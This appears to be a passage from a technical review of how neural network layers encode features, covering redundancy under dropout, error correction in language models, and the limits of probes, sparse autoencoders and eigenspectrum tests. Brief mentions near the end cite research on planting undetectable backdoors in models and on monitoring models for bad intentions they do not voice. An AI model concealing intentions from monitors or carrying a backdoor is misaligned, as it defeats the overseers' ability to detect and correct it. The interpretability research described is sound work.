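The five-neuron code carries the same two signs redundantly. Neurons 1 and 2 carry the first sign, neurons 4 and 5 carry the second, and neuron 3 is positive when the two signs differ. If message 2 loses neuron 1, neuron 2 still carries the first sign. If it also loses neuron 2, the next layer receives 0 0 + − −. Neurons 4 and 5 show that the second sign is negative, and neuron 3 shows that the two signs differ, so the message is + −. Each of the four messages can still be recovered if any two neurons are lost, because every pair of codewords differs in at least three places.

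| Code | Messages that survive losing one neuron | Messages that survive losing two | Chance of identifying a message with certainty at D = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron each | 3 | 2 | 80% |
| Two neurons | 0 | 0 | 64% |
| Five neurons | 4 | 4 | 98% |

The five-neuron code tolerates the loss of any two neurons only because its second value is −1 rather than 0. With 0 instead, message 2 would be 1 1 1 0 0 and message 3 would be 0 0 1 1 1. Losing neurons 1 and 2 from message 2 would leave 0 0 1 0 0, and so would losing neurons 4 and 5 from message 3. The code would still tolerate any single loss. The monosemantic code would also improve if silent neurons had the value −1. Message 1 without its active neuron would then be 0 − − −, which no other message can produce. This matters for ReLU layers, where an activation of 0 often means that a feature is absent.

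Monosemantic codes can also protect messages by repeating them across neurons. With three neurons for each message, all four messages would survive the loss of any two neurons, but the layer would need 12 neurons instead of five. Marshall and Kirchner expect noise to discourage monosemantic codes, but this example suggests that the effect depends on how scarce neurons are.

Neurons can also correct the errors themselves. *Dense Associative Memories with Analog Circuits* (2025) describes a network for the Hamming (7,4) code, which adds three check bits to four data bits so that a decoder can correct any single flipped bit. Seven neurons hold the damaged codeword, and their activity settles into the nearest valid one. The network needs another 16 neurons, one for each valid codeword, so this design would become very large for long messages.

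### Can training find an error-correcting code?

Marshall and Kirchner tested this by training a very deep network to preserve part of its input despite dropout, in a setting where no information would survive without error correction. They compared it with a random network. They used MINE, which trains another neural network, to estimate the mutual information between the input and each layer. This information decayed exponentially with depth in the random network but not in the trained one.

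The result suggests that training can protect information from dropout, but it doesn't show which code the network uses. Plain repetition could have the same effect, and the experiment doesn't show whether the network came close to C(1 − D).

The estimates are also questionable. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023), in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, proved that ordinary dropout leaves the mutual information between a continuous input and a layer either infinite or zero. Dropout usually has some chance of removing no neurons, and the layer can then carry unlimited detail about the input, so any finite estimate is, in their words, "infinitely wrong". Marshall and Kirchner describe their quantity as continuous mutual information, so the objection probably applies to their experiment. It doesn't affect their theorem, which assigns each neuron a finite number of bits.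 Multiplying activations by continuous random noise instead of dropping them would, under mild conditions, make the mutual information finite and allow a sounder version of the test.

### Dropout and the number of features

If redundancy takes up capacity, a network trained with dropout should represent fewer features. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tested this on small networks that had to tell whether certain groups of four bits contained an odd number of ones. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as sums of a few learned directions. They calculated the entropy of the directions' shares of the total activation and converted it into an effective number of features.

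Dropout reduced the number of features counted with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by up to 50%, and narrow networks lost more than wide ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest that spreading each feature over several neurons left room for fewer features, so dropout could increase polysemanticity while reducing superposition. But accuracy also fell, so the networks may just have learned less. The count also depends on how well the SAE works, and Bereska and colleagues recommend using it only to compare networks.

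Two informal studies added dropout to the hidden layer of the toy model. In *Superposition and dropout*, a network with two hidden neurons never stored more than two opposite pairs of features, even when features were rare enough that it would normally store five in a pentagon. Poorer performance didn't explain the difference, since a network without dropout still had much more superposition when its training was stopped at the same performance. But when features were common and differed in importance, dropout slightly increased superposition.

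*Dropout can create a privileged basis in the ReLU output model* found that dropout usually raised the number of dimensions per feature. When features were sparse, low dropout rates pushed their directions away from the neuron axes, while rates above about 50% aligned them with the axes. This alignment is evidence against the idea that noise always favours shared neurons.

A possible reason is visible in the rotated code, where losing the first neuron turns both directions, (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), into the same vector, (0, 0.71). In the aligned code, the same loss removes one feature and leaves the other intact. Sharing neurons helps against dropout only if the code has enough redundancy and the decoder can use it. The toy model's decoder is a single weighted sum with a bias and a ReLU.

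### Redundancy in larger networks

Image classifiers often have redundant neurons. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023), Nanda, Speicher and colleagues trained linear probes on random subsets of the 2,048 neurons in the last hidden layer of ResNet50, a common image network. A probe trained on 20% of the neurons came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR10, a dataset with ten classes. Redundancy decreased when they retrained the network with a narrower layer.

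The number of neurons a probe needs depends on the task. To keep 90% of the full layer's accuracy, Nanda and colleagues could discard 90% of the neurons for CIFAR10 but only 20% for a dataset with 102 kinds of flower. Much of the apparent redundancy may therefore be information that the easier task doesn't need. They trained a new probe for each subset of neurons, so the experiment doesn't show that the network itself would still work without the discarded neurons.

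In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) found something closer to a repetition code. In sufficiently wide image networks, neurons in the last hidden layer split into groups that carried identical information and differed only by independent noise. This happened only when training was regularised (constrained to prevent overfitting) and reached zero training error.

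*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that disabling one attention layer in a language model often led another to compensate, even in models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation across many kinds of text, but it was imperfect and noisy.

This compensation need not be error correction. Suppose one component normally pushes a prediction up and a later one pushes it partly back down. Disabling the first also stops the second from pushing down, which can look like a repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that this opposing push explains self-repair. On a task about judging facts, 68 of the 81 downstream directions examined in four models responded linearly to the strength of the original signal, as the explanation predicts.

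### Error correction in language models

Interference between features also acts as noise, and theoretical designs for computing in superposition remove it during the computation. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes one design that alternates computing layers with error-correcting layers, and another that applies a threshold after each stage. If language models do something similar, later layers should suppress random disturbances but still respond to features.

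Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by turning an activation vector in an early layer towards a chosen direction until the second-to-last layer changed by a set amount. They obtained likely feature directions from pairs of prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and compared each direction with mixtures of two. If x and y are the amounts of the two directions in a mixture, each measured relative to the amount that has the same effect alone, the results follow

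xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

When p is 2, a mixture is as effective as a single direction of the same total size. When p is greater than 2, the mixture has to be larger to have the same effect, so the model is more sensitive to single directions. The median p was 2.30 for the likely feature directions and about 2 for random directions and other controls. The results were similar in six language models.

At p = 2.3, an even mixture has to be only about 5% larger than a single direction. The real effect may be stronger, because the chosen directions probably match the model's features imperfectly. In a toy model with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, and moderately misaligning the directions lowered it to between 2.3 and 2.6.

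Language models may also correct activations without singling out features. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) gave models artificial activations with the same averages and correlations as natural ones. In many layers, the artificial activations shrank while natural ones grew, but after more layers the artificial ones began to grow like natural ones. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that later layers pull unusual activations back towards natural ones. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found regions in which small changes to an activation barely affect the output. These regions emerged during training. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that this kind of stability could be general robustness rather than the error correction that superposition requires.

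In the largest test so far, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (*Fault-tolerant foundation models*, 2026) trained thousands of language models, with up to about a billion weights each, to withstand faults. During training, they randomly zeroed blocks of four entries in the models' matrix calculations. For each model, they estimated the size of an ordinary model that would perform equally well without faults. Dividing that size by the model's actual size gives the share of the model devoted to its task rather than to protection against faults.

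As models grew, the useful share first fell and then rose again. McCourt and colleagues argue that simple repetition would make it fall steadily towards zero, whereas a "good" error-correcting code needs only a fixed proportion of redundancy at any size. They conjecture that if faults are rare enough, the useful share stays above some positive value in arbitrarily large models. Models trained with faults lost almost no capacity until the fault rate exceeded the training rate, while ordinary models deteriorated as soon as faults appeared. These faults remove connections rather than whole neurons, so the C(1 − D) formula doesn't apply directly. The evidence for a good code is indirect, since it comes from how performance changes with size and not from finding the code in the activations.

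## What each code allows an interpreter to read

The recovery results so far assume that the feature directions are known. An interpreter of a trained network usually has to infer both the features and their directions from the activations. The interpreter can look at neurons one at a time, train a linear probe for a property chosen in advance, or train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find candidate directions without labels. How well each method works depends on the code.

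| Tool | Monosemantic code | Polysemantic code with room for all its features | Superposition code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | Each neuron gives one feature and its strength | Each neuron gives a mixture of features | Each neuron gives a mixture, often of many features |
| Linear probe | Recovers any named feature | Recovers any named feature if no direction is a weighted sum of the others | Recovers named features with interference, and may miss some that a nonlinear decoder recovers |
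| Sparse autoencoder | Can return the neuron axes, with some added error | Can find directions that don't line up with neurons | Can suggest more directions than there are neurons, but may split, merge or miss features |

### Six levels of claim

A tool can succeed without showing what the interpreter wants to know. Shi and colleagues separate six claims about a feature, which in plain words are:

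1. **Encoded.** Some decoder predicts the feature from the activations better than a guess that ignores them.
2. **Readable.** A decoder of a stated kind recovers the feature's value to within a stated tolerance.
3. **Identified.** The interpreter has found the feature's own direction, apart from its sign and length.
4. **Replaceable.** The network behaves the same when reconstructed activations replace the real ones.
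5. **Used.** Changing the feature changes the network's behaviour by the route the interpreter proposes.
6. **Explained.** An account in terms of features predicts the effects of changes that played no part in building it.

A claim doesn't always imply the ones before it. For example, the neuron axes needn't be the directions of any features, but they reconstruct any activation vector perfectly, so replacing the vector with its reconstruction never changes the network's behaviour.

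### Single neurons

Researchers usually inspect a neuron by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. In a monosemantic code, a correct description of what those inputs share identifies the feature, because the neuron's axis is the feature's direction.

A convincing description of a neuron can still be wrong. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an early language model. Annotators read sets of sentences that most strongly activated single coordinates of its last layer. They found a pattern in 80% of these sets, in 82% of the sets for random directions, and in 14% of the sets of sentences picked at random. One coordinate received three confident but incompatible descriptions, each based on a different collection of text. Sentences that lie close together in activation space tend to be alike, so almost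 any direction can seem to have a meaning. Testing the description on other text helps, but only an intervention can show whether the network uses the neuron.

Even a neuron that reliably detects a feature may have little effect on the model's predictions. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that detect French text in language models of different sizes. Setting one such neuron to zero raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million weights, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion.

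When features share neurons, setting a neuron to zero can also create a false signal. In the rotated code, when only the first feature is present, the activations are (0.71, 0.71). Setting the first neuron to zero changes them to (0, 0.71). The linear decoder's output for the first feature then falls from 1 to 0.5, and its output for the absent second feature rises from 0 to 0.5.

### Linear probes and two errors of inference

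To train a linear probe, a researcher labels inputs by whether they have a chosen property, records the layer's activations, and fits the weighted sum that best predicts the labels. The neuron axes have no special role in this fit, so a probe works as well on the rotated code as on the aligned one. Success shows that the layer encodes the property and, if the probe is accurate enough, that a linear decoder can read it.

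A probe can detect a property that the network doesn't treat as a unit. Suppose that, as in Thorpe's local code, a layer has separate neurons for red circles and red squares and none for red. A probe that adds these two neurons' activations detects red perfectly among circles and squares. But if the next layer produces "stop" for red circles and "go" for red squares, adding the probe's direction to the activations switches on both neurons and pushes towards both outputs. Nothing in the network responds to red as such. The probe would also miss a red triangle, which activates neither neuron.

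Probes can succeed even on untrained networks. On a randomly initialised chess model, they scored 0.89 for castling rights (whether a player may still castle). Shi and colleagues note that these rights correlate with the move number and the syntax of the game record, which a probe can use even if the model does not represent the board.

A feature can be present even when a linear probe recovers it poorly. For example, if a neuron stores two rare features as h = f₁ − f₂, a linear probe does poorly, but a ReLU decoder recovers both almost perfectly. A more powerful probe is less likely to miss a feature, but it may compute the property itself rather than read it from the layer. A large network trained on raw pixels can detect dogs, for instance, although no feature of the pixels stands for a dog. A claim that a feature is readable therefore has to specify the kind of decoder.

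An accurate probe may also fail to identify the feature's direction. For features with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the linear decoder that recovers the first feature's value exactly has weights (1, −0.75), because it must cancel the second. If a researcher adds (1, −0.75) to the activations to strengthen the first feature, that feature's value rises by 1.56 and the second's falls by 0.94. Adding (1, 0) would raise the first by 1 and leave the second unchanged.

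Averages avoid this problem when the features are independent. The mean activation vector of inputs with the feature, minus the mean of all inputs, is a multiple of the feature's direction, because the contributions of the other features cancel. Makelov and colleagues used such averages to build a dictionary for one task in GPT-2 small, completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Previous research had established which properties matter for this task. Reconstructions from the dictionary preserved the model's behaviour, removing the reconstructions destroyed it, and editing a few properties had the same effect as changing the prompt. This is good evidence that the model uses these directions and that reconstructions from them can replace its activations on this task, but it covers only properties that the researchers already knew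 to look for.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activity varies most, returns at most one direction per neuron, too few for a layer in superposition. Superposition therefore motivated the SAE, whose dictionary can be much larger than the layer. The SAE computes

z = ReLU(Uh + b), ĥ = Dz + c

Here h is the activation vector and ĥ its reconstruction. The entries of z, known as latents, are the SAE's estimates of feature values, and each column of D is a candidate feature direction of length 1. Training adjusts U, D, b and c to minimise

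loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

averaged over many activation vectors. The first term measures the reconstruction error and the second penalises total activity. The researcher chooses the number of latents, often 16 to 64 times the number of dimensions, and the value of λ, which controls how many latents are active at once.

The three feature directions 120 degrees apart show why the penalty on total activity helps. A dictionary of the four directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) can reconstruct every activation vector in the plane, but it uses two latents with a total activity of 1.37 for the second feature, (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary of the three feature directions uses one latent with an activity of 1. Both dictionaries reconstruct each single feature perfectly, so only the penalty favours the feature directions.

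The penalty also makes latent activations too small. If a single feature has strength t and its latent has activation z, the loss is (t − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = t − λ/2. Some newer designs control sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for each input, BatchTopK fixes the average number over a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

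### *Scaling Monosemanticity*

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, showed that SAEs can find interpretable directions in a large commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the residual stream in the middle of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

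One latent responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the dictionary was trained only on text. Others responded to abstract subjects such as deception or security flaws in code. Templeton and colleagues had another Claude model rate how well the descriptions of selected latents matched the text that activated those latents. They also changed the latents' values, and the output of the model under study changed as the descriptions suggested.

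The steering examples are evidence that the model uses the directions of the latents tested. They are weaker evidence about the dictionary as a whole because, as Shi and colleagues point out, they were selected successes with strengths tuned by hand. The largest dictionary has 34 million latents, but this is not a count of features, since about 65% of them were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens and some of the rest may overlap in meaning. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their list of features is incomplete and that they have no rigorous way to test whether it captures the model's computations.

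### Do the latents match the network's features?

The sparsity penalty can favour features that the network doesn't have. In the colour-plus-shape code, a red circle activates one neuron for red and one for circles. A dictionary with one latent per neuron reconstructs this pattern with a total activity of 2. A dictionary with one latent for each of the sixteen objects uses a single latent with an activity of 1.41. If objects appear one at a time and the dictionary has room for sixteen latents, the object dictionary has the lower loss. The researcher would then find a "red circle" latent in a layer that has only "red" and "circle", which is the opposite of the error that the probe for red produced.

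The same saving can cause absorption, in which a latent for a general property is inactive on some inputs that have it. Suppose a layer represents "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" in orthogonal directions. A dictionary with these two directions needs both latents to be active on the word "short". If the second latent's direction also includes "starts with S", that latent can reconstruct the word by itself, and total activity falls from 2 to 1.41. Chanin and colleagues found this in Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google, where a latent for words beginning with S was inactive on "short". When they set the latent for "short" to zero, the model's score for the correct first letter fell by more than 6 relative to other letters, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. An interpreter who looked only at the inputs that most strongly activate the "starts with S" latent would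 not see this exception.

Larger dictionaries can also split one feature among several latents. Makelov and colleagues generated data from two clusters, each representing one feature. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two, so an extra latent in a larger dictionary doesn't necessarily correspond to another feature.

Dictionaries also vary between training runs, and how much they vary depends on the method. With one standard design, 94% of the latents in one run had a close match in another. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that reappeared carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others had weak effects, but together they occupied similar subspaces in every run. The network may therefore have a stable subspace that different runs divide into different directions. If so, a description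 of a latent from one run needn't apply to any latent in another run's dictionary.

Scores on standard tests don't establish whether an SAE has found the right directions. On one language-model benchmark, SAEs scored higher on a randomly initialised network than on a trained one. This result calls for caution because, as Shi and colleagues report, the benchmark compares latents with probes on the same network, and the probes were much weaker on the random one. The difference between trained and random networks is clear in chess, where the correct board is known. SAEs scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board from a trained chess model and 0.01 from a random network, while linear probes on the trained model scored 0.98.

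Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, strengthened the objection with two experiments. In the first, they generated activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43% in that setting and 99.9% when all features were equally common.

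This was a hard test because random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1. Interference from 20 features therefore changes each linear reading by about 0.1 × √20 ≈ 0.45, while a feature's own signal is about 1. Dozens of absent features would look as strong as a typical present one, even to an interpreter who knew all the true directions. But TopK succeeded when features were equally common, so an SAE could still learn the directions in that case. High explained variance therefore didn't guarantee that an SAE had recovered the directions, even where recovery was possible.

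For the second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues restricted what SAEs could learn from real language-model activations. In one version, the columns of D stayed at their random starting values. In another, U did. In a third, each column of D had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value (the cosine is the inner product of two directions of length 1). The restricted SAEs scored close to ordinary ones:

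| Test | Restricted SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Predicting a latent's activity from its description | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a named concept with one latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing a specific fact | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These results undermine the tests more than the SAEs. Every restricted version still trained some of its parameters. The cosine limit is also fairly loose, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the start. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a latent can still turn a long way towards a feature. Fixed columns of D cannot turn at all, and SAEs that had them did markedly worse than ordinary ones at controlling GPT-2 small with a few edits on the name-completion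 task. A sufficiently specific test can therefore detect what training adds.

Absorption and splitting also aren't evidence against superposition, since absorption can occur with only two features in orthogonal directions. A successful SAE doesn't prove superposition. Cammarata objects more broadly in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that, with an SAE, researchers study a second model instead of the network. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) interprets neurons directly.

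### What goes wrong when an interpreter edits a feature

Even if an interpreter knows a feature's direction, editing that feature also changes the readings for other features whose directions overlap with it. Suppose an interpreter tries to erase the first of the three features 120 degrees apart by removing the component of every activation vector along (1, 0). The activation vector for an input with only the second feature changes from (−0.5, 0.87) to (0, 0.87), and the reading for that feature drops from 1 to 0.75. Similarly, adding a feature at strength 2 in the pentagon raises the readings for its two neighbours by 0.62 each. Neither edit affects the readings for other features when the directions are orthogonal, even if every neuron is polysemantic.

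Using an SAE to make edits only when the relevant latent is active can limit the damage, but strong edits can still produce activations unlike any that occurred in training. Shi and colleagues describe tests in which Cassano and colleagues used SAEs to erase concepts from generated images. Between 43% and 61% of the edited images had visible artefacts, compared with 1–2% of the unedited ones. The latents had located the concepts well enough, however. When Cassano and colleagues used them only to find the affected patches, and then replaced those patches, the artefact rate for one method fell from 57% to 16%.

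The inputs that activate a latent can be a poor guide to what the latent does. In a preliminary experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a language model had to choose which of several latents with similar activating text would steer a given prompt. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.457 from the activating text alone. The score improved to 0.355 when the model was told which output tokens and later latents each candidate affected.

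Simpler methods often work better than SAE latents for concepts that researchers can name in advance. Wu and colleagues compared ways to make a model write about a chosen concept while staying fluent and following instructions. On a scale from 0 to 2, prompting scored 0.894, adding a difference of average activations scored 0.239, and using SAE latents scored 0.165. Other researchers later improved the SAE result substantially by choosing latents more carefully, but prompting remained better.

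SAEs have a clearer advantage when nobody has identified the unwanted feature in advance. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's professions from text in which gender and profession were perfectly correlated. They found 67 latents in a small language model that influenced the classifier, and a person read their descriptions and removed 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose from 24% to 76%, while removing 55 random latents changed nothing. The person still had to know which cues were relevant, but nobody had to supply examples that separated gender from profession.

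### Can an efficient code be unreadable?

Better tools might not overcome all these difficulties. Marshall and Kirchner argue that there are efficient codes that no practical decoder could read. Their example is a network that receives a prime number p, a suitable base g and an exponent x, and outputs gˣ mod p, the remainder when gˣ is divided by p.

With p = 23, g = 5 and x = 9, the output is 11, and someone who sees it can recover x by trying all 22 possible exponents. With a 2,048-bit prime, computing the output takes at most about 4,000 multiplications, but trying every exponent is infeasible. Finding x from the output is called the discrete logarithm problem, and no known method for ordinary computers solves it in a practical time for well-chosen primes of this size.

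The argument then has three steps:

1. An optimal code in the final layer keeps only the information needed for the output, so it contains gˣ mod p and no separate copy of x.
2. A decoder that recovered x from this layer in polynomial time (a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length) would also solve the discrete logarithm problem in polynomial time.
3. If no such solution exists, neither does the decoder.

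The layer still determines x, since each exponent from 1 to p − 1 gives a different output. In terms of the six claims, x is encoded but not readable by any efficient decoder. Marshall and Kirchner add that with a suitable encryption scheme in place of the exponential, such a decoder couldn't recover a single bit of the input. The argument requires only that such a network exists, whether or not training would find it.

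That makes the proof secure but limits what it shows about typical networks. Marshall and Kirchner acknowledge that nobody knows how hard neural network codes are to decode on average. The difficulty in their example also comes from the function rather than the density of the code. A layer that stored three copies of gˣ mod p would be highly redundant and just as hard to invert. The two-neuron code for four messages has no redundancy, yet anyone with its table of codewords can read it at once.

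An interpreter may not need to recover x. Researchers usually choose the inputs, so they already know x and want to know what the network has done with it. "This layer holds gˣ mod p" would be an excellent answer. If each neuron held one binary digit of that result, the code would be monosemantic with those digits as the features.

The features that a network uses should also be easier to read than the input it has discarded. If later layers respond to a feature, they already extract what they need from the activations with a limited amount of computation, and an interpreter who has the weights can run the same computation. That computation may still be hard to understand, and Marshall and Kirchner cite research on planting undetectable backdoors in machine learning models as a sign that it sometimes will be. But the discrete logarithm argument doesn't establish that the features ordinary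 networks use are hard to understand.

### The move away from complete decomposition

In practice, researchers have not achieved complete explanations. Anthropic researchers who traced computations through SAE-like latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Shi and colleagues note that even these successful cases captured only a small part of the model's mechanisms.

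*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems by December 2025. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announces a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to decompose models fully into interpretable components. That team now prioritises work that could improve safety within 18 months, such as monitoring models for bad intentions that they don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

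Monitoring a model and finding the cause of its behaviour require different claims about features. A monitor can work if a warning sign is readable, even if nobody has identified its direction. To find the cause of unwanted behaviour, researchers need evidence that the model used a particular feature, which usually means changing that feature and observing the result.

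## Classifying a layer's code from its overall activity

Single neurons, probes and SAEs suit different codes, so it would help to know which code a layer uses before trying to interpret it. Marshall and Kirchner propose a test that uses only the statistics of the layer's activity and requires no list of features. The test comes from neuroscience, where researchers can record many neurons at once without knowing what any of them represents.

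### From activations to an exponent

A layer's principal components are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much its activations vary along them. Their variances make up the layer's eigenspectrum. Marshall and Kirchner summarise it in a single number:

1. Record the activations of the layer's ReLU units on many inputs. In very large layers, keep only every second or third unit, or fewer, so that less than 8,000 remain.
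2. Compute up to 1,000 principal components and their variances.
3. Plot the logarithm of each variance against the logarithm of the component's number, and fit a straight line through components 10 to 50. The fit uses Huber regression, which outliers affect less than ordinary least squares.
4. Read off the slope, α.

A straight line on this plot means that the variance of component k is proportional to k^α. Component 50 has about a third of the variance of component 10 if α is −0.7, a fifth if α is −1, and a twenty-fifth if α is −2.

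Marshall and Kirchner interpret a steep fall as redundancy, because the layer then uses only a small part of the space of possible activation patterns. A slow fall indicates a dense code that uses most of the space. They estimate that a power law reduces the capacity C of a layer of m neurons to about

C − |α| m log₂(m/e)

For 1,000 neurons and α = −1, the derivation gives a loss of about 8.5 bits per neuron, more than half the capacity of a 16-bit neuron. The loss should be half as large, because the derivation treats the variance of a component as its range, but the range grows with the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance.

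The codes for four equally likely messages, from the discussion of dropout, show which kinds of redundancy an eigenspectrum reveals.

| Code | Variances of the principal components |
|---|---|
| One neuron for each message | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0 |
| Three neurons for each message | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, then nine zeros |
| Two neurons | 1, 1 |
| Five neurons | 2, 2, 1, 0, 0 |

The two-neuron code has no redundancy and a flat eigenspectrum, while repeating each neuron three times makes the spectrum drop sharply to zero. The five-neuron code is harder to classify because it carries only two independent signs but has three nonzero variances. Its third neuron depends on the product of the two signs, which is uncorrelated with either sign, so principal component analysis counts the product as a separate dimension. An eigenspectrum therefore shows linear redundancy but can miss other kinds.

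The exponent can also indicate redundancy where there is none, or fail to detect it where it exists. Suppose each of 1,000 neurons represents its own independent feature, and the variance of the kth feature is 1/k. Then α is −1, although no neuron carries any information about another. Now suppose the layer instead has 100 independent features of equal variance, each copied onto ten neurons. This code is highly redundant, and its spectrum has 100 equal variances followed by 900 zeros. The line through components 10 to 50 is therefore flat, so α is 0, as for a dense code.

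### Random projections and smoothness

Marshall and Kirchner expected redundant codes to be easier to read with linear probes. To examine this, they showed a network a series of frames in which a dot moves in a circle. They projected each frame's activations onto three random directions, so the series traced a curve in three dimensions. If the code is smooth, neighbouring frames produce similar activations, so the curve is smooth too. They measured roughness by the "action", which is half the squared speed along the curve, added up over time.

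They argue that the average action is half the sum of the variances in the eigenspectrum. With the first variance set to 1, the sum is 1 + 2^α + 3^α + …, which is finite if α is below −1 and infinite otherwise. They therefore place the boundary between smooth and discontinuous codes at α = −1.

The sum can be infinite only in a layer with unlimited width:

| α | Sum for 1,000 neurons | Sum for 1,000,000 neurons | Sum without limit |
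|---|---|---|---|
| −1.3 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| −1 | 7.5 | 14.4 | Infinite |
| −0.7 | 23.7 | 207.5 | Infinite |

In a layer of any real size, the sum is finite for every α and changes gradually as α passes −1.

The derivation has a larger problem. Marshall and Kirchner define the action by the speed of the curve, but their proof calculates its variance. Shuffling the frames would make the curve jump from place to place without changing its variance, so variance can't measure smoothness. Calculating the speed also gives a different threshold. If the kth component of the response to the dot oscillates at a rate proportional to k, it contributes k² × k^α to the squared speed, and the total is finite only when α is below −3. They also estimated α from photographs and the action from the moving dot, but the formula requires both to come from the same inputs.

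In the image network experiment, early layers produced jagged curves and later layers produced smoother ones. The change occurred roughly where α fell below −1, but many other things also change with depth, so the pattern doesn't show that the exponent determines smoothness.

### Image networks, brains and GPT-2 XL

The image network was an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Marshall and Kirchner name ImageNet as its training data in their results, but CIFAR-10 in their methods. The most likely explanation is that the encoder, a ResNet-18, was pretrained on ImageNet before they trained the whole autoencoder on CIFAR-10.

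Without dropout, α was just below −1 in the early layers, above −1 in the middle layers, and at or below −1 in the last layers. Marshall and Kirchner conclude that the code is more redundant at both ends of the network than in the middle. The early layers are weak evidence for this, because natural images have a spectrum with about the same exponent, which these layers may just preserve. In the last layers, the spectrum clearly departed from a power law, so α describes it only roughly.

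Changing the dropout rate is a better test, since the noise dropout adds should encourage redundancy. Higher rates generally made α more negative and the curves smoother. Random projections also explained more of the input's variance. In middle and late layers, the spectrum developed a step, especially at higher dropout rates, as it would in a linear error-correcting code. The step wasn't sharp, and Marshall and Kirchner suggest that the network had learned a partly nonlinear code. But the sparse parity experiments of Bereska and colleagues suggested that dropout can also make a network represent fewer features. Fewer features would leave fewer directions with much variance, so a steeper spectrum could reflect lost features as well as added redundancy.

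Stringer and colleagues (2019) measured the same exponent in the visual cortex of mice, where Marshall and Kirchner report that it is consistently just below −1. They cite similar results for macaques, and a value of about −0.7 for zebrafish, which resembles the slow decline in artificial networks. With 20% dropout, the autoencoder's exponent was very close to −1, as in mice. Marshall and Kirchner suggest that large animals have found a good balance between capacity and robustness, and that sufficiently large artificial networks might do the same.

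Their own results for GPT-2 XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights, don't support this suggestion. The model is far larger than the autoencoder, but its exponent stayed at or above −1 at every depth. The comparison is also rough, because an eigenspectrum depends on the inputs as well as the code, and text and photographs have different statistics.

Marshall and Kirchner also tested whether random projections of GPT-2 XL's activations were easier to explain than single neurons. GPT-4 wrote a description of the text that activated a neuron or projection, and a second model used the description to predict activations on new text. The explanation score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Scores for single neurons were fairly high in the first layers, fell until about two-thirds of the way through the network, and then rose. Scores for random projections followed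 the opposite pattern, so Marshall and Kirchner propose using the two sets of scores together.

The levels of the two curves may not be comparable, because the neuron scores came from earlier work by Bills and colleagues, who used GPT-4 for the predictions, while Marshall and Kirchner used an older model. A random projection with a good score isn't necessarily a feature, because annotators in the BERT experiment described earlier found patterns in random directions about as often as in the model's own coordinates.

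### Codes with the same eigenspectrum

Even a perfect measurement of the eigenspectrum wouldn't settle any of the three questions. The first is whether each neuron responds to only one feature. Suppose two independent features have variances of 4 and 1. In the aligned code, each feature has its own neuron, so the neurons have the same variances. In the code rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, and both neurons have a variance of 2.5, with a covariance of 1.5. The principal components undo the rotation, so the eigenspectrum is 4 and 1 in both cases.

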